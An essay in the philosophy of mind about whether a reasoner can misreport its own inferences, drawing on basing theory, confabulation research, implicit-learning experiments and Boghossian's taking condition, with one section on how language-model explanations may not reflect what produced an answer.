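# Can a Reasoner Be Wrong About the Structure of Its Own Inferences?

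## Inference, self-report and five ways of misdescribing one's own reasoning

People can usually say how they reached a conclusion, and others usually believe them. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether this trust is justified, and the same question now arises for computer programs that write out reasons for their answers. A reasoner might be wrong about what it started from, what kind of step it took, or the order of its steps.

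Ana is standing at a railway station in the snow and concludes that her train is cancelled. When a friend rings and asks how she knows, she sincerely answers that it is snowing and that snow cancels trains. But she drew her conclusion because the platform was empty at ten past eight on a weekday, when it should have been full of people. If it had been crowded, she would have expected the train to come despite the snow.

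### Inference, form and basing

An inference is a transition from some thoughts or statements (the premises) to another (the conclusion). The transition depends on how the premises and conclusion are related, not on mere association. Inferring need not take much effort. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained in the night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, concludes that they are wet, and chooses shoes accordingly. This thinking is conscious but quick and nearly automatic, as is Ana's.

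The inference Ana states has two premises: it is snowing, and if it is snowing, the train is cancelled. Replacing the subject matter with letters gives its logical form: if P then Q; P; so Q. Logicians call this form, and the rule that allows the step, modus ponens. An inference is valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Form* explains that any risk of error in a valid inference lies with the premises. Ana's stated inference is valid, but it may still mislead her because trains often run in snow, in which case a premise is false.

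The same entry notes that "inference" can mean either a process, in which a thinker draws a conclusion, or a set of propositions, one of which supposedly follows from the others. Ana's answer to her friend includes both an argument about trains and an account of how she reached her conclusion. He can check the argument with a little logic and a call to the railway, but he can't check her account that way, and it could be false even if the argument is sound.

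The autobiography is about basing, the relation between a belief and the reasons that actually produce or sustain it. Ana has the snow as a reason, in that she believes in it and could defend her conclusion with it, but she did not use it. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, distinguishes justifiable beliefs from justified ones. A belief is merely justifiable when the person has good enough reasons for it, and justified when she has also made the right connection between the reasons and the belief.

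Philosophers disagree about what connects a belief to the reasons it is based on, and the answer affects how much room there is for mistakes. The usual view is that the connection is causal, though not just any cause will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* repeats Alvin Plantinga's example of a man who sees Sylvia, drops his tea, scalds his leg and believes that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause the belief but is not part of his evidence for it. Keith Lehrer challenged the causal view with the case of a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves his client innocent, but he so wants the culprit to have been found that the argument alone could not convince him. Lehrer thought the lawyer still knows, because of the argument, that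 his client is innocent. Alvin Goldman replied that it seems wrong to call this knowledge if the lawyer believes only because of the cards.

*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) lists rival accounts of what a belief is based on, including one that makes the basis depend on whether a reason seems good to the person, and another that appeals to what she would say in defence of her belief if asked. On the second account, Ana's answer would go a long way towards making itself true, and a sincere person could hardly be wrong about her premises. That seems to make accurate self-report too easy. In the encyclopedia's entry on basing, a cult leader tells a member, Ezekiel, that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this at once, but it would be very odd to say that his belief about the price of bread now rests on his belief in God. In any case, Ana's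 friend wants to know what led her to her conclusion and what would change her mind, which are causal questions.

The questions of how Ana formed her belief and why she now holds it can have different answers. After saying that the snow is her reason, she may begin to rely on it. If the platform then fills with people and she still believes, because of the snow, that the train is cancelled, her answer correctly explains why she now holds the belief, though it is still wrong about how she formed it.

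### Five things to get wrong

In the first version of the case, Ana is wrong about her premises. She cites the snow, but she actually reasoned from the empty platform and a thought such as "an empty platform at that hour means a cancelled train." She happens to be right about the form, because her actual inference also has the form "if P then Q; P; so Q."

A premise can contribute to an inference without the thinker noticing it. *Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) cites an experiment in which Reverberi and colleagues showed people a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, then flashed p for 50 milliseconds between masks, too briefly for them to see it consciously. This made q easier for them to process. Flashing q instead did not make p easier to process, although the statement had mentioned p too. A mere association between p and q would not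 explain this difference. Processing q more easily falls short of believing it, but a person in that position who explained her thought by what she knew she had seen would have to leave out a premise.

Ana could also identify the right sentences but mistake the form of her inference. Suppose she did reason from the snow, and that she learned that snow cancels trains from a railway notice, in which "snow" meant a fall deep enough to bury the rails. She sees only a flurry. Her words follow the pattern of modus ponens, but "snow" means different things in the two premises, so the underlying pattern is "if P then Q; R; so Q", which is invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logical form gives an example from Plato, in which someone infers that a dog is your father because it is a father and it is yours. If "mutt" replaces "father", the inference is valid even though the wording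 is almost the same, so wording is an unreliable guide to form. Philosophers disagree about whether a thinker's own concepts can mislead her in the same way.

A reasoner can also be wrong about which rule she followed. Ana says she reasoned from the general fact that snow cancels trains, which suggests that she held that fact in mind as a premise and applied modus ponens to it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a system with a built-in routine that moves from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". Such a system follows a rule, but not a logical one, because the rule is tied to rain and streets, whereas modus ponens applies to any subject matter. Ana's mind might contain a similar routine for snow and trains, with no "if" anywhere in the process. Both procedures produce the same thought this morning, but they would produce different results if someone persuaded her that snow no longer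 stops trains on her line. If she had used the general fact as a premise, she would give up her conclusion along with it, whereas the routine would still produce that conclusion.

The direction of an inference is easiest to mistake when a person's beliefs would support it either way. Joseph Tolliver's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on basing, is a physics student who believes that a pendulum of a certain length has a certain period, and also that a pendulum of that period has that length. She measures the length and calculates the period. Her general beliefs would equally have let her calculate the length from the period, so a list of everything she believes would not reveal which way she went. Ana would make a mistake about direction if she got a text message about the cancellation while climbing the stairs, expected for that reason to find nobody on the platform,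 found nobody, and later said she had inferred the cancellation from the empty platform. She would be right about both facts, and right that she believed them, but she would be citing as evidence something she had in fact predicted.

Finally, the inference Ana states may have played no part in producing her conclusion. The thought of a cancelled train may have come to her with the first flakes, as it does every winter, because she has so often experienced snow and cancelled trains together. This would be association, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish from inference by what can change it. Evidence can change an inference, but an association can persist even after argument has convinced someone that the two thoughts have no bearing on each other, until she has encountered each often enough without the other. If Ana formed her belief this way, her remarks about snow make up a valid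 argument, but she composed it when the phone rang, after she already held the belief.

Jonathan Schaffer's "debasing demon", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in the same entry, is an extreme version of this idea. Unlike Descartes's demon, which fills a mind with false beliefs, Schaffer's may leave a person's beliefs true and her available reasons adequate, but make the beliefs rest only on reasons that fail to justify them. It may also give her mistaken beliefs about which belief rests on which reason. Schaffer argues that not even her belief in her own existence is safe, since the demon might mislead her about her reason for holding it. At most, the argument shows that errors about basing could in principle be everywhere, and experiments are needed to find out how common they are.

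### False accounts, incomplete accounts and bad reasoning

People always leave something out when they describe their own reasoning. If Ana had told her friend only that the platform was empty, she would have left out the hour and the day of the week, without which an empty platform means little, but everything she said would still have been true of her reasoning. An account becomes false when it gives a role to something that played none, or gets the form, rule or direction of the inference wrong.

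The encyclopedia's entry on basing compares cases with two sufficient reasons to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the fifth alone would hold it up. If the snow and the platform were each enough for Ana, and she relied on both, then "because it is snowing" is incomplete but not false. To find out whether each was enough, one would have to know what she would have believed on a dry morning with the platform empty, and on a snowy one with the platform full.

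A mistake about one's reasoning is also different from a mistake in it. Ana reasons validly from an empty platform and the belief that an empty platform at that hour means a cancelled train, but she misdescribes her inference. Her sister might say, "When a train is cancelled, the platform is empty. The platform is empty, so the train is cancelled." That argument is invalid, because the railway may have moved the train to another platform, yet it may be exactly how the sister thought. If so, a logician who checks both statements for validity will accept Ana's and reject her sister's, even though only the sister's describes her reasoning accurately.

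### Introspection, self-report and confabulation

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own states that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence cannot use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) adds that introspection concerns only current or very recent states and processes, so if Ana explains her reasoning next week, she will be relying on memory. A self-report is anything a reasoner says about its own states or processes, whether or not it comes from introspection. Ana might produce hers by noticing the snow, reflecting that people generally expect cancellations when it snows, and supposing that she must have done the same. Her friend on the telephone could have explained Ana's reasoning in the same way.

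Researchers disagree about how often people explain themselves in this second way. Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, discusses both the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argue that people's reports about their mental processes draw on an implicit common-sense theory, and Ericsson and Simon, who worked out when such reports are reliable. One may call a false report about the causes of a judgment a failure of introspection, or conclude, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection allows, that people cannot introspect such causes at all. On the second reading, Ana could know what she believes and feels without being able to introspect what led her to believe it.

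Confabulation is a sincere but false account of why one judged or acted. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to define it by its lack of grounds, because a person without access to the relevant evidence may be right by accident. That is a fair point. If Ana theorised about herself and happened to be right, she would be no better informed about her own mind than if she had been wrong. Bortolotti grants, though, that most confabulations are false.

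She also distinguishes three people who each say they picked a pair of stockings because it was the brightest of four, when the four were identical. Sylvia chose her pair because she believed it was the brightest, so her explanation is accurate even though her belief is false. Roberto chose his because of where it lay on the table, so his explanation is false and he is confabulating. Position influenced Swati too, but she took the question as a request for a good reason to choose that pair, and tried to give one. Ana may be doing the same. "How do you know?" can be an invitation to defend a claim, and someone who answers with the best argument she can think of isn't saying anything about her own past thinking, even if her friend hears it that way.

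Ana's answer is good evidence that she believes the train is cancelled and that she thinks snow cancels trains. It is weaker evidence that the second belief produced the first. Suppose her friend knows that this line runs in all weathers. If he takes her stated reason for her real one, he will dismiss her warning and set out for the station, though nothing he knows counts against what convinced her, the empty platform. If he tries to change her mind by telling her about the line, he will be puzzled when he fails. Anyone who relies on a stated reason to correct a reasoner or to predict what it will conclude next time needs that reason to have helped produce the conclusion.

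### How a language model produces an answer and an explanation

A large language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. To choose the next token, the program turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the lists and mixes in information from earlier tokens, using values set during training. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and goes through the layers again. A twenty-token answer takes twenty passes, and within each pass the program computes activations without writing any words.

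Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps can affect what follows. For example, the model can use a subtotal it wrote earlier. But the steps may have no effect if the activations determined the answer before the first step appeared. Something in the question that the steps never mention may also have influenced the answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which stated reasoning matches what produced the answer.

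Suppose someone describes the snow and the empty platform to a model, asks whether the train is cancelled, and gets the answer yes. If she then asks how it reached that answer, the program adds her question to the text and runs a new series of passes to produce a fitting continuation. In the usual design, these passes can draw on activations from earlier positions in the text, so information about the first computation may be available, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the explanation uses it. People often blame snow for a missing train in the human writing used to train such models, and a model could produce Ana's sentence from that pattern alone, regardless of what in the activations led to the yes.

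## Structure that is present, used, noticed and reported

Ana can describe the structure of her inference only if she has some access to it. Whether she could easily miss structure that is explicit in her thinking depends on what makes information explicit, and there is more than one account of that.

### What makes information explicit

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, contrasted a structural view of explicit information with a process view. On the structural view, information is explicit in a system when a distinct object there encodes it, as ink on a page encodes a sentence. On the process view, explicitness depends on how easily the system can extract and use the information. Kirsh leaned towards the process view. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, quotes his remark that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed", but reads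 him as also requiring a distinct object.

The number 84 illustrates what Kirsh had in mind. In binary it is 1010100, which stands for 64 + 16 + 4. Every power of two except 1 is even, so a number is even exactly when its binary numeral ends in 0. A process that looks at the last digit can tell in one step, however long the numeral is. If the same number is written as a product of primes, 7 × 3 × 2 × 2, a process has to search the list for a 2, and if the number is odd it has to check every factor. With a tally of 84 strokes, it has to cross them off in pairs and see whether one is left over. All three notations determine that the number is even, but only the binary numeral lets a process find this out immediately.

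The order depends on the question. Divisibility by 7 is easy to find in the list of factors, but finding it from the binary numeral requires division. The order also depends on the process, since a device that reads binary numerals from the left must read six digits before reaching the one that matters. Kirsh's proposal allows for both, because it measures explicitness by the computation a particular creature needs to extract a particular piece of information.

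The strict form of the proposal counts information as explicit only if it can be extracted in constant time, meaning time that does not grow with the size of the representation. One critic replied that almost no sentence of natural language would then count as explicit, and that the ordinary distinction between explicit and implicit was coherent enough to keep. The reply has some force, since longer sentences take longer to read, yet a plain written sentence is most people's first example of an explicit statement.

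Steiner objects instead that the process view confuses how a system stores a content with what the system can do with it. The view counts information as explicit whether the system is retrieving it now or merely could. It also excludes representations that are physically present and have effects if they are in a specialised part of the mind that other parts cannot reach. Steiner also rejects the strictest structural view, which he finds in Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, because it requires sentence-like parts and brains seem to store contents in overlapping patterns of neurons. He requires only a distinct structure whose function at the time is to carry the content. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also takes a middle position, keeping a structural requirement while treating explicitness as a matter of degree.

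### Rules that a system follows without stating them

Some information guides a system even though none of the system's tokens express it. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains a distinction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew in the early 1980s. A system that holds readable tokens meaning "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" represents both facts explicitly. It represents implicitly that Eeyore has ears, because this follows from those facts, even if the system never derives it. A pocket calculator represents arithmetic in a third way, which Dennett called tacit. It gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up a rule, because engineers designed its circuits to behave as arithmetic requires. A calculator that found its answers in a stored table would also display 4, so a user can't tell from the display alone which kind of calculator produced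 it.

Dennett also reported a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the rival program contained no token with roughly that meaning. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) worked out several ways this could happen.

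The program's tendency to move its queen too early might come from the order in which it considers its pieces. Suppose it starts with the least valuable and turns to a more valuable one only when no earlier move scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggression, few opening moves will score well enough, and the program will reach the queen too soon. Cummins compares this with a fault-finding system that tests capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Whenever that system is testing capacitors, the power supply is working, but the system need not store a statement that it is.

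Or the tendency might come partly from the opponents' play. The program may have poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good players exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins compares this to directions such as "two lefts, then a right", which a visitor can follow to his house without being told where it is.

Cummins argues that even if the program contained an instruction to deploy the queen early, the chess system would execute the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. The interpreter, the software that runs the program, may read the instruction from a file on a disk, but the chess system does not. The chess system does represent the positions of the pieces and can use those representations as premises, but it has no premise about when queens should move.

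A routine added to answer questions about the program's play would find no belief about the queen to read out in any of these versions. It could still detect the habit as an opponent would, by keeping a record of past games and counting how often the queen came out early, and then report it accurately.

Cummins's other example is closer to human reasoning. A novice repairer believes that appliances don't start when they are unplugged, and infers that she should check the plug. An expert just checks the plug when an appliance won't start. If asked why, she might well cite the novice's belief, which she also holds and which justifies the check. But if she no longer reasons from that belief, she is wrong about which rule she followed.

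### Four grades of structure

People tend to use "explicit" for four conditions that are better kept separate. Structure is present when the system encodes it, either in a token or in how the system is built. It is used when it affects what the system does. It is noticed when the system represents that the structure is there, and reported when the system says so.

Suppose a depot labels its parcels with binary numbers. A camera that photographs the label 1010100 stores the final 0, but nothing the camera does depends on that digit, so the structure is present but unused. (Similarly, finding information in a language model's activations is not enough to show that the model uses it.) A gate that swings left when the last digit is 0 and right when it is 1 uses the digit, but no part of the gate represents that the label ends in 0 as a fact about the label. If an engineer added a memory that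 stored "this label ends in 0", the structure would be noticed, in the thin sense that applies to a machine, but it would still go unreported without a screen or a printer.

Human reasoning provides examples too. Ana may remember a line in the timetable that plays no part in her conclusion about the train. She may use the conditional to reach that conclusion without thinking about conditionals. And she may realise that she based her conclusion on the platform but tell her friend about the snow because it is quicker to explain.

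A report does not guarantee that the other conditions hold. A screen that displayed "even" for every parcel would be correct about half the time, even with no connection to the labels. To find out whether a correct report depends on the structure it describes, one has to check whether the report changes when the structure does.

Suppose Ana's belief that an empty platform means a cancelled train has an "if" and two clauses as real parts. Suppose also that a mechanism in her mind takes this belief and a thought that matches the first clause, and produces the second clause. The structure is then explicit on the structural view, because a token with those parts exists. It can also be explicit on the process view, because the mechanism may respond to the parts immediately.

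For this to work, the mechanism must behave differently depending on whether the "if" is there. It does not also need a representation meaning "this belief is a conditional". That would be a second-order representation, which is a representation of another of the system's own representations. Ana's belief is about platforms and trains, while the second-order representation would be about that belief. A mind could have the belief and the mechanism without the second-order representation, just as the depot could have the gate without the memory. So structure can be explicit and be used in inference without the reasoner noticing it.

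A mechanism that responds to the "if" can be said to register it, and so to represent it in some sense. In that sense, the position of the gate also represents the last digit, although the gate only directs parcels. Ana could notice or report what her mechanism registers only if it reached the processes that form her thoughts about herself. Responding to structure also cannot always require a separate representation of that structure, because the representation would have its own structure, and responding to that would require another representation. Steiner notes that even defenders of the strict structural view accept that a system must have some built-in rules to avoid a regress.

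The argument shows what is possible. It does not settle how often human reasoners fail to notice the structure they use, or whether such a transition counts as an inference if the thinker has no view about why the conclusion follows.

### From knowing something to representing that one knows it

A person can likewise know something without being aware of knowing it. Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, begin with someone who sees a cat and has a representation meaning "this is a cat". The representation works as knowledge because she treats it as reflecting how things are. It represents the cat but not the fact that this is knowledge or that the knowledge is hers.

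To represent "I know that this is a cat", a person must represent that she has a representation of this being a cat, that it is accurate, that she takes it to be accurate, and that it came about in a suitable way, for example by sight. Dienes and Perner argue that representing oneself as knowing a fact requires an explicit representation of the fact, but a person can represent the fact without representing herself as knowing it.

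They also take up the philosopher Gordon's suggestion that people can often go straight from "this is a fact" to "I know this", with no further information about their own minds. Once Ana judges that her train is cancelled, she can say that she believes it is cancelled. But she can't conclude "I inferred it from the empty platform" in the same way, because the fact that the train is cancelled doesn't show how she came to believe it. Dienes and Perner's list allows for this, because a person can represent herself as taking something to be true without representing what caused her to.

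Some structure may be missing from a thought. Dienes and Perner point out that a person can think of someone as a bachelor using a single concept, with no separate parts for "male" and "unmarried". Her thought implies that the man is unmarried, but it has no part meaning "unmarried" for her to notice.

### A shortcut that children used before they reported it

It is hard to test whether people use structure before they notice it, because experimenters usually have to rely on people's reports to learn what they noticed. A participant may notice something but forget it before anyone asks, or remember it but not mention it because the question seemed to be about something else.

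In *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) compared each report with a separate measure of what the child had done. They gave German second graders problems of the form a + b − b, such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add and then subtract, or see that the last two numbers cancel and just say 18. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes the design. Of the 39 children tested, 31 did not use the shortcut in the first session. The experimenters randomly assigned these 31 to two groups and saw them once a week, for eight sessions in all. In four of the later sessions, one group received only a + b − b problems, while half of the other group's problems had the form a + b − c, where the shortcut does not work.

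After each problem, the experimenter asked the child how she had solved it. If she had solved the problem within four seconds, shown no sign of calculating and said she had not added or subtracted, Siegler and Stern counted this as the shortcut. If she was as fast and showed no sign of calculating, but said she had calculated, they counted it as an unconscious shortcut.

Almost 90 per cent of the children used the unconscious shortcut before the reported one. Their solution times averaged 12 seconds on the three problems before they first used the unconscious shortcut, and under three seconds on the problem where they first used it. This sudden drop suggests a new method rather than steadily faster arithmetic. In the group that received only a + b − b problems in those four sessions, children used the unconscious shortcut 80 per cent of the time on the three problems just before they first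 reported the shortcut, compared with 9 per cent over the whole experiment. If the classification is right, these children relied on the repeated number but described a calculation they had not done.

The design largely avoids the problem of late questioning, because the children were asked about each problem just after finishing it. When every problem allowed the shortcut, Siegler and Stern found that 80 per cent of children reported it within five problems of their first fast answer, so the children did not lack the words to describe it. A child might still have noticed the shortcut at once but said she had calculated, thinking the adult wanted proper sums. Solution times cannot rule this out, but we would then have to explain why so many children became more candid a few problems later, when asked the same question.

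Siegler and a colleague, Araya, built a computer model that suggests another reason for the delay. In the model, a strategy becomes reportable once the total time spent using it passes a threshold. Slow addition passes the threshold on its first use, but the shortcut is so quick that it needs several uses. Siegler and Araya designed the model to reproduce the children's results, so it offers a possible mechanism but not independent evidence for it.

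### Knowing that a string is grammatical without knowing why

We have to infer from the children's speed that they used the structure. Dienes and Scott (2005), in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, relied on accuracy instead, and asked people directly what each judgment was based on. They distinguish judgment knowledge, which is knowing that an item has a certain structure, from structural knowledge, which is knowledge of that structure. Native speakers often have conscious judgment knowledge without conscious structural knowledge. They are sure that a sentence is ungrammatical but can't say what is wrong with it.

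In their first experiment, 25 volunteers saw strings of letters such as M, T, V, R and X, one string at a time for five seconds each, and copied them down. Each volunteer's strings followed one of two artificial grammars, which are sets of rules about which letters may follow which. The volunteers were told that there were rules only after they had copied the strings. They then judged whether each of 58 strings, some new and some familiar, obeyed the rules, and went through the whole set twice. Half the strings came from each grammar, so those that were correct for one group were incorrect for the other. People were therefore unlikely to succeed just because some strings looked more natural.

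After each judgment, the volunteers ticked the basis for it. "Guess" meant they might as well have tossed a coin, and "intuition" meant they had some confidence but no idea why they were right. "Rules" meant they had used a rule they could state if asked, and "memory" meant they had recalled a string or part of one. There was also an option for knowledge they had before the experiment, but no one ticked it.

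Participants classified 64 per cent of strings correctly, where chance would give 50. They attributed 81 per cent of their judgments to guessing or intuition, and were above chance with both. For the 15 people whose answers allowed a comparison, accuracy was 65 per cent on these judgments and 76 per cent on those they attributed to rules or memory. So conscious structural knowledge went with higher accuracy, but people could still perform above chance without it. When they ticked "intuition", they were aware of knowing something but not of the structure they were relying on.

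Asking after every judgment leaves people little time to forget, and the options made clear that fragments of strings counted as well as rules. This is more sensitive than asking people at the end to describe a grammar. But the answers still depend on how sure each person needs to be before reporting a rule. A cautious volunteer who had half noticed that M often comes first might tick "intuition" because she did not trust her idea enough.

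Dienes and Scott therefore looked for differences in behaviour that would go with the ticks. An earlier researcher, Arthur Reber, had suggested that someone who consciously applies a wrong rule should make the same mistake again when the same string comes round. Among the ten people with enough data, the ratio of repeated mistakes to single ones was higher when they cited rules or memory than when they cited guessing or intuition. Across two experiments, Dienes and Scott also found that instructions to search for rules helped conscious structural knowledge, and that doing a second task at the same time harmed it. These findings make it harder to treat the ticks as mere differences in caution, though ten people is a small sample.

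The experiment does not show that the volunteers had learned the grammar. Dienes and Scott leave open whether the structural knowledge consisted of rules, fragments or whole strings, and any of these could produce above-chance answers. A volunteer who ticked "intuition" could therefore have been comparing each string with examples she had copied. If so, a researcher who said she was following an unconscious rule would also be wrong about her reasoning.

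## Whether inferring requires seeing that the premises support the conclusion

The volunteers who ticked "intuition" judged strings correctly without knowing what their judgments rested on. Some philosophers would deny that the volunteers inferred these judgments. On their view, a person infers something only if she sees, or at least thinks she sees, that her premises support it. If they are right, Ana could not have inferred anything from the empty platform unless she regarded it as a reason to expect no train. It would seem to follow that nobody can be wrong about her premises by overlooking one she used.

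### The case for the taking condition

Boghossian builds the case for this requirement on his example of a person who remembers last night's rain and concludes that the streets are wet. Her inference must involve more than thinking of the wet streets after thinking of the rain, since all sorts of thoughts follow one another. It must also involve more than one belief causing the other. In Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, drops his tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts, but he doesn't infer this from her presence. The causal chain in that example is indirect, so a direct one might still be enough. Boghossian answers with the example of a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, immediately thinks how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought leads directly to the second, yet he doesn't infer the suffering from the fun.

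Boghossian finds the missing element in a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as making a judgment because one is aware of other truths that justify it. People can infer from false beliefs, and they can infer badly, so Boghossian amends Frege's account to require only that the thinker judge her premises to be true and take them to support her conclusion. Under the resulting taking condition, a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The depressive fails the first half, since he doesn't regard his fun as evidence of suffering. Someone could also fail the second half by recognising that certain facts support a conclusion but believing it for some other reason.

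The examples show that inference needs more than causation, but the extra ingredient might be something other than taking the premises to support the conclusion. Boghossian also argues that reasoning is something a person does to work out what her beliefs support. He adds that taking explains two otherwise puzzling things. First, a mathematician would be upset to learn that her premises only make her conclusion likely, while a scientist often would not mind. The difference seems to lie in how each took the premises to bear on the conclusion. Second, it seems that nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Even if the theorem follows from them, an ordinary person can't see that it does without the proof, and so can't take the axioms to support it.

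Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, say that a theory of inference must separate inference from other changes of mind, allow for bad inferences, and explain how inferring is something people do. They think the taking condition helps with all three, but they leave open whether taking is a belief about the premises, a matter of following a rule, or a disposition to treat the step as correct. How much taking would protect Ana from error depends on which of these it is, because she could easily have a disposition without noticing it but could hardly overlook a conscious belief that the platform supports her conclusion.

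### Carroll's regress

The simplest proposal is that taking is a belief, and that this belief joins the premises. Lewis Carroll showed what goes wrong with it in 1895, in a short dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Carroll has the two discuss a step from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third line.
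- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, which becomes a third premise, but he can accept all three premises while doubting that they lead to Z. So Achilles needs D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D as well, still does not accept Z, and asks for E. Some months later, the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

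Ana would be in the same position if inferring always required the rule as a premise. She believes that the platform is empty and that an empty platform at that hour means a cancelled train. To conclude that the train is cancelled, she would have to add the premise that if both of these are true, the train is cancelled. She would then need another premise before she could use this longer argument.

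The regress rules out any theory on which every inference has, among its premises, a statement that the premises support the conclusion. At some point a thinker has to draw a new conclusion from what she accepts, and accepting another premise cannot replace that step. People can still think about the rules they use. Ana may well believe the extra conditional, which is true, and she might occasionally reason from it. Taking the premises to support the conclusion could also still be part of inference, if taking is something other than accepting a premise. The regress doesn't settle what else it might be, or whether inference needs it.

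### What taking might be, if it is not a premise

The belief about support might stay in the background. Boghossian objects that a background belief presumably differs from a premise in that the conclusion does not rest on it, and a theory of inference should explain what it is for a conclusion to rest on something. He also worries that children may reason without having the concept of one belief justifying another. For example, a boy playing hide-and-seek may lack that concept when he sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and reasons that his friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree.

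Boghossian instead treats inferring as following a rule. Someone who follows the rule "answer emails at once" treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer it, so following the rule seems to include taking. But if she follows it by knowing what the rule requires, noticing that an email has come, and concluding that she must answer, then following the rule involves an inference. Since every inference was supposed to involve following a rule, a second regress begins. Boghossian concluded at that stage that rule-following can't be analysed any further.

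Boghossian later became more hopeful. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he argues that in basic cases a thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion because it simply strikes her that they do, not because she has inferred it. This taking can then guide her without a further inference, much as a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left guides her stroke. In quick inferences the taking is tacit. He compares it to knowing how to unlock a phone, which guides the owner's finger while she thinks about something else.

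On this view Ana can still be wrong about the rule, because Boghossian allows that a person may take her premises to support her conclusion without knowing which principle connects them. She can also be wrong about her premises. Boghossian has in mind reasoning in which the thinker is aware, or can become aware, of why she moves from some beliefs to others. That would exclude a premise that Ana could never discover, but not one that she could discover and doesn't, because a friend is waiting on the telephone and the snow comes to mind first.

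Boghossian also rejects the view that a person's reasons are whatever she would cite if someone asked her. Her answer can be good evidence of what led her to the conclusion, but it can't be conclusive.

Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, criticizes the appeal to tacit taking. He points out that if a tacit belief is to justify a conclusion, the thinker must be able to make it explicit, and it isn't obvious that ordinary people who reason with "if" and "and" could do so. He proposes that a feeling that the step is reliable accompanies inference, much as feelings of certainty accompany remembering. People can have this feeling about an invalid step and lack it about a valid one, as when a reader understands every line of a proof but can't see why one of them follows. Shea describes the feeling as a crude signal without internal structure. If Ana has only this feeling to go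 on, she may be able to tell that her thought makes sense, but not whether it came from the platform or the snow.

Others give up the condition altogether. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that automatic processes inside a person could not satisfy it, and takes this as a reason to drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference.

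### Bare and rich transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer an alternative in which the rule need not appear in any thought. It depends on constituent structure, the way a representation is built from meaningful parts. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into "bananas", "are" and "often yellow", and someone who cuts it into "bana" and "nas a" gets pieces that mean nothing. One can cut a picture of a banana anywhere, and each piece will still show part of the scene. Representations with constituent structure are "discursive". A transition from one mental state, A, to another, B, is then inferential if and only if it meets three conditions:

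1. A and B are both discursive.
2. The system has a built-in rule whose "if" part A satisfies because of A's constituent structure, and whose "then" part B satisfies because of B's. (The rule may also respond to the meaning of logical words such as "not".)
3. No intervening factor is responsible for the move from A to B.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use "bare inferential transition" for a move between thoughts that follows a built-in rule. A rule is built in when, other things being equal, any representation that fits its "if" part leads the system to produce one that fits its "then" part. Suppose a mind has a built-in rule that takes it from any thought of the form "X is an adjective-noun" to "X is a noun". When it thinks that Bertha is a brown cow, it will then think that Bertha is a cow. The mind can follow this rule without containing a statement of it, just as a calculator can add without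 containing one for addition, so Carroll's regress never starts.

The words "other things being equal" allow for some failures. Lack of memory or brain damage can block a built-in rule, but a belief or a wish can't. However much Ana dreads missing her appointment, her dread can't stop modus ponens from producing the thought of a cancelled train. On this account, the Tortoise isn't much like a person. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it hard to imagine a mind like ours that attends to "p" and "if p then q" without distraction and decides not to conclude q.

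They treat misinference as a performance error, which happens when another system interrupts the normal process or when something at a lower level, such as a blow to the head, disturbs it. Some bad steps are not even misinferences. If a person believes "if P then Q" and "not Q", and thinks of P only because she associates it with "not Q", she has made an association, not an inference.

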